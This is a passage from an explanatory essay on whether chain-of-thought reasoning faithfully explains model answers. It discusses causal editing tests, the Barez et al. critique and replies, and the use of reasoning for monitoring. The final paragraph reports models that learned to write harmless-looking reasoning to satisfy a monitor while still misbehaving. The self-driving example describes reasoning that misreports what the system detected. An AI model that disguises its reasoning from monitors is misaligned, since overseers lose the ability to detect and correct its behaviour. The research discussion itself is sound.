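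Asiaee tested the method on networks that recognise handwritten digits and on circuits in GPT-2 Small, not on chains of thought. The mathematics applies to any score between 0 and 1, but the auditor still needs the controls to determine whether a changed answer reflects content or disruption.

### Does influence make an explanation faithful?

Even a careful audit may show only that a step influenced the answer. Some critics of this research argue that the chain from question to reasoning to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

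An explanation can be true even if editing it doesn't change the answer, because the network could work out the answer internally and then write an accurate account of how it did so. A changed answer doesn't prove the explanation true either, because the answer could depend on the text in a way the text doesn't state. For example, the written reasoning might give one ground for B while its wording contains a hidden signal that favours B on another.

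The critics also doubt that a model should follow edited reasoning. In *Project Ariadne*, an agent that keeps its answer after someone edits its reasoning to deny global warming is still accurate, though its answer contradicts text it didn't write. Similarly, researchers who find self-repair inside a network treat it as a complication, not as proof that the components they were studying are useless.

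In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argued for a stricter standard. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, including 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. In their example, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its written reasoning reports no obstacles. Engineers who trusted the reasoning would look for the wrong fault.

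Barez and colleagues require the steps of an explanation to be sound, causally relevant and reasonably complete. If replacing a statement with its opposite doesn't change the answer, they consider the statement irrelevant. They propose checking relevance by editing the text, training a second model to recognise reasoning that had no effect, or patching activations. They accept that reasoning can pass such tests and still be unfaithful, because it may omit other things that affected the answer.

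Both sides therefore agree that influence isn't sufficient, but they disagree about whether it is necessary. As stated, the Oxford test is too strict. In the example where either step 3 or step 4 is enough, both would count as irrelevant, even though changing both changes the answer. Requiring the answer to depend on some set of steps that includes the one in question would fix this. Barez and colleagues do discuss redundant pathways, but they treat the lack of an effect as evidence that the model wasn't relying on the written step.

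An account can be accurate without affecting the answer, as in the critics' example, but reading the account can't show that it is accurate. An auditor would have to change the internal process it describes, then check that both the account and the answer change to match. The auditor therefore still needs causal evidence, even though the text itself need not cause the answer.

The requirement of completeness is harder to apply. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to the Oxford paper's title, argues that tests based on hints mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures. Models were also much more likely to mention the hint when allowed to generate more text, doing so in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

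How much completeness matters depends on the purpose. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines only whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, and its experiments suggest that the reasoning might. Monitoring can work through association alone, as long as the association holds. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which the association failed. Developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor, and the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.
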